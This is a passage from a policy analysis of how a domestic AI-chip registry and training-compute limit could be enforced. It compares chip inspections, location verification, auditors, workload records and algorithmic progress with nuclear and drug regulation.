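The DEA intends to visit every manufacturer of Schedule I and II drugs, and every distributor of Schedule I drugs, once a year. Under the eCFR, the timing of visits to other manufacturers and distributors depends on circumstances, including the firm's record of compliance. There are several thousand registrants for each investigator, so an ordinary doctor may never be visited. A chip regulator should be similarly selective and concentrate on the largest holders.

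BIS is the agency most likely to run a chip registry, but it is the worst prepared to inspect the chips. It has no regular program of visits to domestic data centers. Avellar (2026) writes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, and struggles to carry out the checks it already makes. The Trump administration requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal 2027, more than twice the $191 million it had in fiscal 2025. Avellar thinks even the full amount wouldn't be enough.

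The bureau's export work is also growing. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes a November rule that extends licensing for chips going to other companies' data centers abroad, including in five additional countries. BIS has to review each license application and may also have to check the site. Unless Congress set money aside for domestic inspections, export enforcement would probably take most of any budget increase.

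A domestic chip law could fund inspections by letting the regulator charge the chip owners it inspects. License holders pay for nearly all of the NRC's budget, and registration fees pay for the DEA's diversion control program. The NRC also bills companies for inspectors' time, at roughly $300 an hour in recent years. BIS can't charge for export licenses and depends on Congress for funding.

### Announced and unannounced visits

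The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 allows for "periodic" audits, which don't have to be unannounced. Rehman, who criticizes this wording, notes that nuclear inspectors make random visits as well as scheduled ones. In the firearms case that *Burger* quotes, the Supreme Court called unannounced and even frequent inspections "essential" to deterrence.

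NRC rules for power reactors go further and forbid a plant to let its staff spread word of an inspector's arrival unless the inspector asks for an announcement. Kansas gives the kennels in the Tenth Circuit case 30 minutes from the inspector's arrival to make the premises available. A similar limit would suit a count of chips, since nobody could bring back 125 heavy servers in half an hour, but it would be too long for a check of what the chips were computing, because an operator could delete that evidence in seconds.

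If inspectors visited twelve times a year on known dates, an owner could move a thousand H100s to a secret site after one visit and return them before the next. A 23-day training run on those chips would fit in that gap and exceed the draft treaty's training limit. If scheduled visits were more frequent, the owner could pause the run, return the chips for each count and resume afterwards, though moving the servers each time would be expensive.

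If the inspectors choose n dates at random, the chance that at least one falls within the 23 days is about:

1 − (1 − 23/365)^n

The next table applies this to 100 large data centers. It assumes that each visit takes two inspectors three days, including travel and paperwork, and that each inspector works 200 days a year. At the NRC's hourly rate, a visit would cost about $14,400.

| Random visits per site each year | Chance of a visit during the 23 days | Inspectors needed | Annual cost |
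|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 3 | $1.4 million |
| 4 | 23% | 12 | $5.8 million |
| 12 | 54% | 36 | $17 million |
| 46 | 95% | 138 | $66 million |

A visit during the right period could still miss the loss, because inspectors would check only a sample of the chips. If each site held 100,000 chips, monthly visits would cost less than $2 per chip per year, which is little for chips worth about $30,000 each. Recruiting and training 36 people who understood data centers well enough to recognize a dummy server would be harder than paying for the visits. Smaller sites would add a lot to the total cost, since travel to a site with 500 chips costs about as much as travel to one with 100,000.

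Monthly visits would still leave the owner with almost an even chance of escaping detection. An owner with billions of dollars of equipment at risk might not take that chance, but a government determined to enforce a limit probably wouldn't want to rely on that deterrent. Electronic checks could supplement the visits by querying every chip's identity daily. The visits would then mainly confirm that the replies were genuine.

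### Physical inspection against signal timing

In October 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published the most extensive comparison of these methods so far. As Feldgoise told Tavenner, they examined five families of methods:

- physical inspections;
- mail-in inspections;
- video inspections;
- inventory management tools;
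- geolocation, which includes satellite positioning, estimates from the networks a chip connects to, and signal timing.

Only physical inspections and signal timing were judged verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The other methods fell short on security, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability. Satellite positioning may not work here. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, its signals are too weak to get through data center walls, and cheats can easily fake them.

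The CSET researchers then compared the cost of the two remaining methods in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Physical inspection never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing. They recommended that BIS initially accept any method that meets the four criteria, and considered inspections a useful supplement, especially for following up leads. Feldgoise also said that signal timing has serious limitations.

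The low running costs of signal timing make this result plausible. According to Transformer, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, estimates that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million. The system would need 100 to 500 trusted servers near the world's main data centers, at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Once the servers are running, another check costs almost nothing, whereas every inspection needs another trip. Renting cloud servers, as in a demonstration on H100s that Transformer describes, might reduce the cost further.

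But the study concerned exported chips, and its ranking may not hold for a domestic training limit, because signal timing is poor at telling nearby buildings apart. If an owner moved chips from a registered data center in Virginia to a warehouse 30 kilometers away, the reply would take at most about 0.3 milliseconds longer, which ordinary network delays could easily hide. An inspector visiting the data center would notice the empty racks at once. Domestic visits should also be cheaper than visits abroad, because inspectors wouldn't need a foreign government's permission.

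Signal timing also works only while a chip is connected. Avellar notes that it gives limited information about chips in transit or in a warehouse. The CAIS Action Fund points to on-site audits as an option for air-gapped data centers, which have no connection to outside networks. Owners might air-gap their data centers to avoid remote checks, so a regulator should visit those sites more often.

Stolen keys are another weakness. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognizing each chip by its hardware characteristics instead of a stored key. Their method identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. The result is promising, but a registry of millions of chips would include many more near-matches, and some owners would try to imitate another chip's fingerprint.

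Avellar suggests checking signal timing first, then sending inspectors or asking for a live video tour if something looks wrong. The video tour is the questionable part, because Avellar acknowledges that an owner could stage the scene or generate it with AI, and the CSET researchers didn't consider video secure enough. For a domestic registry, I would add random visits to sites where nothing looks wrong, because an owner who had successfully faked the signals would never trigger an inspection.

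### Accredited private auditors

BIS could also let private firms do some of the visits. Avellar's July 2026 report favors verification that relies on companies and existing technology, since BIS can't hire enough people to check every large buyer. The exporter could do some checks, and independent auditors accredited by BIS could do others. No accreditation system exists yet, though two other IAPS researchers, Onni Aarne and Erich Grunewald, have proposed one.

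Using outside auditors could work quite well inside the United States. Cloud companies already pay them to examine security, so many data centers have procedures for admitting them and protecting customers' information. The same auditors could count chips on the same visits. The NRC uses outside reviewers in a similar but more limited way. It requires plants to get independent assessments of their accounting systems, but it still sends its own inspectors.

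An auditor who finds problems may lose the customer. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had chosen and paid the firms that measured their pollution. In a two-year experiment, they assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

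A chip regulator could copy all three changes by collecting the fees, choosing the auditor for each site and having its own inspectors recount the chips at a few sites soon afterwards. An auditor that had certified a hall full of dummy servers would then risk losing its accreditation. But chip counts are harder to repeat than pollution measurements, because an owner might return missing chips between the audit and the recount. The government inspectors would therefore need to arrive within a day or so.

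The government probably couldn't avoid the Fourth Amendment by using private auditors, because courts can treat a private firm that searches on the government's orders as a government agent. An accreditation law would therefore need the same provision for warrants when an owner refuses entry. An auditor assigned to a declared data center would also have no reason to visit an unregistered warehouse, so the regulator would still have to find those sites.

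## How accelerators differ from uranium and opioids

The five largest chip designers had shipped about 20 million chips by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. A regulator looking for a hidden training cluster might be searching for a thousand of them. The NRC and the DEA face similar searches, but their methods rely on facts about uranium and pills that don't always hold for chips.

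### Scale

A chip registry would fall between nuclear material accounting and drug registration in size. The accelerator figures below are worldwide, so an American registry would cover fewer chips.

| | Nuclear and radioactive material | Controlled drugs | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | About 36,000 online reports a year on sealed sources | About 6.5 billion doses of oxycodone and hydrocodone sold to pharmacies and other retail registrants in 2022 | About 20 million chips shipped by late 2025 |
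| Holders | About 977 license holders with tracked sources | More than 2.2 million registrants | Five companies with 71% of capacity, plus an unknown number of others |
| Sites | Two private plants in the top category of nuclear material | Tens of thousands of pharmacies, plus hospitals and clinics | Single sites with as many as 300,000 H100-equivalents by mid-2025 |

Concentrated ownership would make AI chips much easier to register. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A regulator could list most of the capacity by dealing with these five companies, which already keep good records.

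Epoch AI estimates that Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the world total, so the total is about 20 million. The 29% held by owners outside the top five is therefore about 5.8 million, enough for 5,800 clusters of a thousand. Their holdings are also growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that the world stock tripled in 2025, so it was under 7 million when the year began. Even if the smaller owners still had 37% of it then, as in early 2024, they had at most 2.5 million, so their stock more than doubled in a year while their share shrank.

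Growth has continued in 2026. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over a year. If that rate held through 2026, the world would have about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimates that about 800,000 TPUs, Google's own AI chips, shipped in the third quarter. That is about 8,700 new registry entries a day from one product line. Bulk uploads would make the paperwork manageable, but Google was also due to start selling TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic in 2026, so a registry would have to track chips that used to stay with Google.

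Production is even more concentrated than ownership. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, controls about 90% of the world's most advanced chip fabrication. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips. A regulator could compare the memory makers' reports with TSMC's. If the memory makers reported supplying enough for 1.1 million chips and TSMC reported packaging 1 million, the regulator would need an explanation for the difference. Huawei's chips, about 6% of those sold in 2025, come from a separate supply chain, but that matters less for an American registry.

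The growth of individual sites makes inspection harder. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025. A thousand missing H100s would be 1% of the smaller site and 0.3% of the larger one. To have a 95% chance of noticing the loss, inspectors would have to check about 300 chips at the smaller site and 900 at the larger one.

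### Interchangeable computing power

Chips have serial numbers, which uranium and tablets lack, and these help a registry a great deal when someone steals or sells a chip. They help less with enforcing a training limit, because the limit applies to computing power and the finished model is the same whichever chips supplied that power.

Chips are more interchangeable than uranium in one way. Nobody can make a bomb directly from reactor fuel enriched to 5%, however much they have. A bomb maker would first have to enrich it further, in a plant that needs its own license. A developer who can't get enough powerful chips can connect a larger number of weaker ones without needing a comparable plant.

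Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips by dividing each one's speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. A TPUv7, a recent Google chip, counts as about 2.3 H100s, so about 435 of them could replace a thousand H100s. Replacing the same thousand with A100s would take about 3,170 under the export rules' formula. A loss report should therefore name the model, because a TPUv7 has about seven times the computing power of an A100. These conversions use rated speeds, and real performance can differ.

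Using weak chips in place of strong ones takes more electricity. Epoch AI estimates that leading chips have become roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year, so a chip six years older than the best available would need about 7.5 times as much power for the same work. An evader could use old chips to avoid new purchases that a registry would record, but would pay much more for electricity.

The number format affects how much warning inspectors have. The 23-day estimate for a thousand H100s assumes 16-bit arithmetic, but major labs now widely train in 8-bit formats, which are about twice as fast. If the law counted an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, the same cluster would reach the draft treaty's limit in about 12 days, leaving inspectors who rely on random visits about half as long to catch the training run.

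### What the chips are doing

Accelerators have a wider range of common uses than uranium or opioids, and this difference weakens a registry more than any other. Most licensed uranium goes into reactor fuel, and most prescribed oxycodone treats pain, but a rack of H100s might be ranking search results, simulating proteins or training a prohibited model. Much of the world's AI computing power goes to users other than the leading AI labs, so owning a thousand chips is hardly suspicious in itself.

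The DEA faces a milder version of the problem when a doctor prescribes a lawful drug. A prescription for a controlled drug is valid only if a practitioner issues it for a "legitimate medical purpose" in the usual course of professional practice. The pharmacist who fills it shares the responsibility. A prescription record shows the patient, doctor, drug, dose and date, but not whether the patient is in pain. Investigators have to infer that from signs such as very high doses, identical prescriptions for many patients or people driving hours to see one doctor. The Supreme Court made prosecutions harder in *Ruan v. United States* (2022), which requires prosecutors to prove that a doctor who produces evidence of authority to prescribe knew or intended that the prescription was unauthorized.

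Once the facts are known, a training limit is simpler to apply than a standard for opioid doses. Two doctors can disagree about a dose of oxycodone, but whether a training run used more than 10^24 operations is a matter of counting. The facts are harder to get, though, because chip jobs don't come with anything like a prescription. Researchers have proposed several kinds of workload records to supply this information.

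| Record | What it reveals | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prescription | Patient, doctor, drug, dose and date | Whether the patient needs the drug |
| Cloud billing data | Customer, chip-hours, chip types, network layout and power | What the customer computed |
| Automatic workload classification | Whether a job looks like AI training | Whether the run was allowed or disguised |
| Counters on the chip | How many operations the chip did | Which run they belonged to, and whether someone altered the count |
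| Re-running part of a declared job | Whether the declared code and data give the declared result | What the chips did in undeclared hours |

Cloud companies already collect the billing data. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim for these companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold, without reading the customer's code. A warning at a quarter of the draft treaty's limit would come after about 139,000 chip-hours. A training run on 1,000 H100s would reach that in six days, but a company answering chatbot questions on 10,000 H100s would reach it in 14 hours, so nearly every large customer would trigger a warning.

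Classifiers could narrow the list. Ansari reports that classifiers using signals such as power, network traffic and processor use have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Suppose a cloud company runs 10,000 large jobs a month, of which 1,000 are training, and the classifier is wrong 5% of the time in each direction. It would flag 950 training jobs and 450 others, leaving investigators with 1,400 jobs to examine, nearly all of them lawful. It would also miss one prohibited run in 20, and a developer trying to hide a run could probably raise the chance of escaping detection. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against customers who disguise their work, and their accuracy falls when customers spread training across several providers.

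Counting operations on the chip would measure the regulated quantity directly. H100s already have counters for this, but Nvidia designed them for debugging and they are accessible through the firmware. Ansari considers them the weakest metering design against a dishonest owner, though they could be useful where cloud companies cooperate. Leading chip firms might need 18 months to four years to develop purpose-built meters, which might then take another four years to become widespread.

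Re-running declared jobs gives better evidence but requires the customer's code and data. Scher and Thiergart propose re-running them in a data center that both sides trust not to leak secrets. That trust would be hard to establish between rival governments. It should be easier within one country, where courts can punish a leak, though companies may still object.

Both comparisons with the DEA are weaker when a developer owns its data centers. A cloud company is somewhat like a pharmacist, an outsider with a business to lose who can refuse a suspicious order. A developer that uses its own chips fills the roles of doctor, pharmacist and patient, so there is no outside cloud company to refuse the order.

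### Chips that can't easily train

Regulators could also make some chips less useful for training. Scher and Thiergart find one version especially promising, in which a data center would put, for example, 128 chips in a group with fast links inside and a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection could carry a chatbot's answers, since text takes up little space, but it would slow down training across several groups, which requires sending updates for all of the model's weights.

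For a model with 10 billion weights, at two bytes each, an update is 20 gigabytes. Sending it over a connection of one megabyte a second would take about five and a half hours. If the groups exchanged updates at every step, a run of 10,000 steps would spend more than six years on communication.

However, researchers have developed ways to train over slow connections by exchanging updates less often and compressing them. If these methods reduced the traffic 2,000-fold, the six years would shrink to little more than a day. Stopping such a run would require a far slower connection, which might be too slow for some lawful uses. A group of 128 H100s could also reach the draft treaty's limit by itself in about six months, so inspectors would still need to check inside each group.

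For chips, this is the closest equivalent to low-enriched uranium, which owners can use in a reactor but not directly in a bomb. Inspectors could check a data center's wiring without reading any code, but the regulator would need to keep monitoring the wiring because a technician can change a cable much faster than anyone can enrich uranium.

### Electricity and heat

Chips emit no radiation for border detectors to pick up, but their electricity use is a partial substitute. A current AI chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, and Epoch AI estimates that an AI data center uses roughly twice as much power as its chips alone. At that rate, 16 chips would need about 32 kilowatts, 1,000 about 2 megawatts, and 100,000 about 200 megawatts. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compares the largest systems' consumption to that of a medium-sized city.

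A 200-megawatt data center is hard to hide from the local utility. A 2-megawatt one is much less conspicuous, since many hospitals and factories need that much power. Ansari gives the example of BLOOM, a language model whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, about what a large office building might use.

Even at a large site, power use can't show what the chips are doing. Climate simulations, molecular modeling and financial calculations can all draw heavy, steady power, like AI training. Infrared images may reveal the heat from an undeclared building, but not what its chips are computing. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would misclassify other work as training, so a regulator can't yet say how many sites would be wrongly flagged.

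Power data are more useful as a check on the register. If a company registers 50,000 current-generation chips at a site that draws 200 megawatts, the site is drawing enough electricity to run another 50,000. The extra power use may have an innocent explanation, such as inefficient cooling or other equipment, but it would give inspectors a specific reason to visit.

For smaller sites, regulators would have to track the chips themselves. Scher and Thiergart recommend focusing on chips rather than data centers, partly because distributed training can link many sites. They suggest that groups of about 5,000 chips at separate sites could be combined for a large training run. Each site would draw around 10 megawatts, so it might be visible to a satellite or utility without looking unusual.

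### Goods that last

A patient takes an oxycodone tablet once and a reactor gradually uses up its fuel, but a chip keeps working for years. A thousand stolen H100s running for five years could complete about 79 runs of 23 days, each at the draft treaty's limit. A single missed theft is therefore more serious for a chip registry than for the DEA, since each missing tablet can do harm only once.

Durability also gives investigators longer to find the chips. A stolen opioid tablet may be consumed the same evening, while a stolen accelerator has to run for weeks somewhere with power and cooling to be useful. Investigators may also spot it when someone sells it or sends it for repair.

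Chips leave frontier training long before they stop working. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. Companies then use them for other work or sell them. A registry would need to keep tracking these older chips, even though their owners have less reason to keep the records up to date.

Rapid growth makes older chips a smaller share of total capacity. If capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year and no chips retire, a registry that covered only new chips would include 62% of capacity after one year, 85% after two and 94% after three. But if that registry started at the end of 2025, it would still be missing about 20 million H100-equivalents when it reached 94%. Retirements would eventually reduce that number, but a training limit needs an opening inventory much sooner.

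### Renting chips from a distance

A list of uranium or drug holders is useful partly because people generally need to have the material to use it. By contrast, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier AI developers don't own the chips they train and run models on. The Colossus 1 data center, for instance, belongs to SpaceXAI, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. An inspector with a register of owners could find the data center, but the register would list SpaceXAI rather than Anthropic.

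For years, American export law did not reflect this distinction. BIS concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export controls. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, data centers could therefore give customers remote access to chips even when shipping those chips to the same customers would have required a license.

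The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, partly closed that gap. It requires a license to export or transfer advanced chips if the supplier knows that a data center will use them to provide significant computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A subsidiary elsewhere counts if its ultimate parent is in one of those places. Data centers that already provided such services must get a license by 17 February 2027 or face future export restrictions.

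"Significant" means a combined TPP above 12,000,000, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 758 H100s. The rule adds up computing power across "linked" data centers, which share resources and balance work as a single system. It also covers later changes of use. If a data center in Malaysia lawfully buys chips for local customers and later rents enough of them to a Chinese company, the data center needs a license at that point, even if it wasn't involved in the original export.

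A domestic chip law could use both provisions, since a training limit also has to cover chips that change customers without moving. But it would need a lower threshold, because the BIS rule wouldn't require a license for 758 H100s, which could reach the draft treaty's limit in about a month at half their rated speed. It is also unclear whether data centers would count as linked if a customer rented 700 H100s from each of two unconnected cloud companies and joined them over the internet for one training run.

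The exemption for commercial recommender systems shows how hard it is to regulate chips by use. A social media company can rent far more than 758 H100s to choose which videos to show people, because BIS considers that harmless, but it could also train a language model on the same machines. To apply the exemption correctly, the data center has to know what its customer is computing, which it can't learn from billing data.

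Regulators already ask for lists of users in some cases. A January rule in the Federal Register (2026) requires applicants for certain chip export licenses to name remote users from China and seven other places, and to show that the recipient will screen customers. For a domestic registry, the regulator could ask every large cloud company for a similar list of each customer's name, parent company and chip-hours, then count rented chips toward each customer's total. The November rule won't supply this information for the United States, because it concerns overseas data centers.

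Remote rental does have an advantage for enforcement, because a cloud company can cut off a customer in minutes, whereas a pharmacy can't take back tablets it has already sold. This only helps if the regulator learns about a run before it finishes.

### Better algorithms

The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little, and the IAEA has used the same 8-kilogram figure for decades. Drug potency is less predictable because chemists keep inventing stronger drugs. Fentanyl, for example, is about 100 times as potent as morphine by weight. But the DEA can control each new drug by name. A better training algorithm, by contrast, makes every existing chip more capable at once without changing any entry in the registry.

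Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. If a model needs 100,000 H100s today, the number needed to reach the same capability after t years is:

100,000 ÷ 6^t

The next table shows the result, with a slower threefold rate for comparison. It assumes that each run lasts 23 days at half the chips' rated 16-bit speed, so the first run uses about 10^26 operations. It also assumes that the rate stays constant and that the improvements work as well in small runs as in large ones.

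| Years from now | H100s needed at sixfold a year | Operations at sixfold a year | H100s needed at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 16,700 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 33,300 |
| 2 | 2,800 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 11,100 |
| 3 | 460 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 3,700 |

The run would fit under the draft treaty's 10^24 limit after about two and a half years at the sixfold rate, or a little over four at the threefold rate. Newer chips would further reduce the number of machines needed, since performance per chip has grown by a factor of roughly 1.6 a year. Measuring capacity in H100-equivalents corrects for faster chips but not for better algorithms.

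The registration threshold would last longer than the training limit. A cluster of 460 H100s is still well above the draft treaty's cap of 16, so its owner would have to register. If the number of chips needed fell sixfold a year, it would be nearly five years before the original run could fit on 16 chips.

A regulator could keep lowering the training limit, but not for long. To hold capability constant at the sixfold rate, the 10^24 limit would have to fall to about 4.6 × 10^21 after three years. Sixteen H100s could exceed that in a week, and a single one in about three and a half months. The registry would then have to cover individual chips, including many in university labs and small offices. Rulemaking also takes time. Under the June amendment, Commerce would have a year to finish its first chip security rules, and the number of chips needed could fall by five-sixths in that year.

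Anthropic's own account suggests this is already happening. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the European Union's threshold for its strictest AI obligations from 10^25 to 10^26. The higher threshold would miss most of those models.

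Kaplan also wrote that outside estimates of Claude's training compute had usually been too high. Regulators who rely on such estimates could misjudge which developers are near a limit, whereas audited chip-hours would let them measure compute directly.

The table may still exaggerate how quickly a limit would become obsolete. Researchers need chips to test new algorithms, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A country that restricted large training runs and monitored big clusters might slow the experiments that make smaller runs more capable. But it couldn't stop people from using algorithms already published, or from training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. No one knows how much the restrictions would change the sixfold rate, so it would be unwise to fix a threshold in law for more than a year or two.
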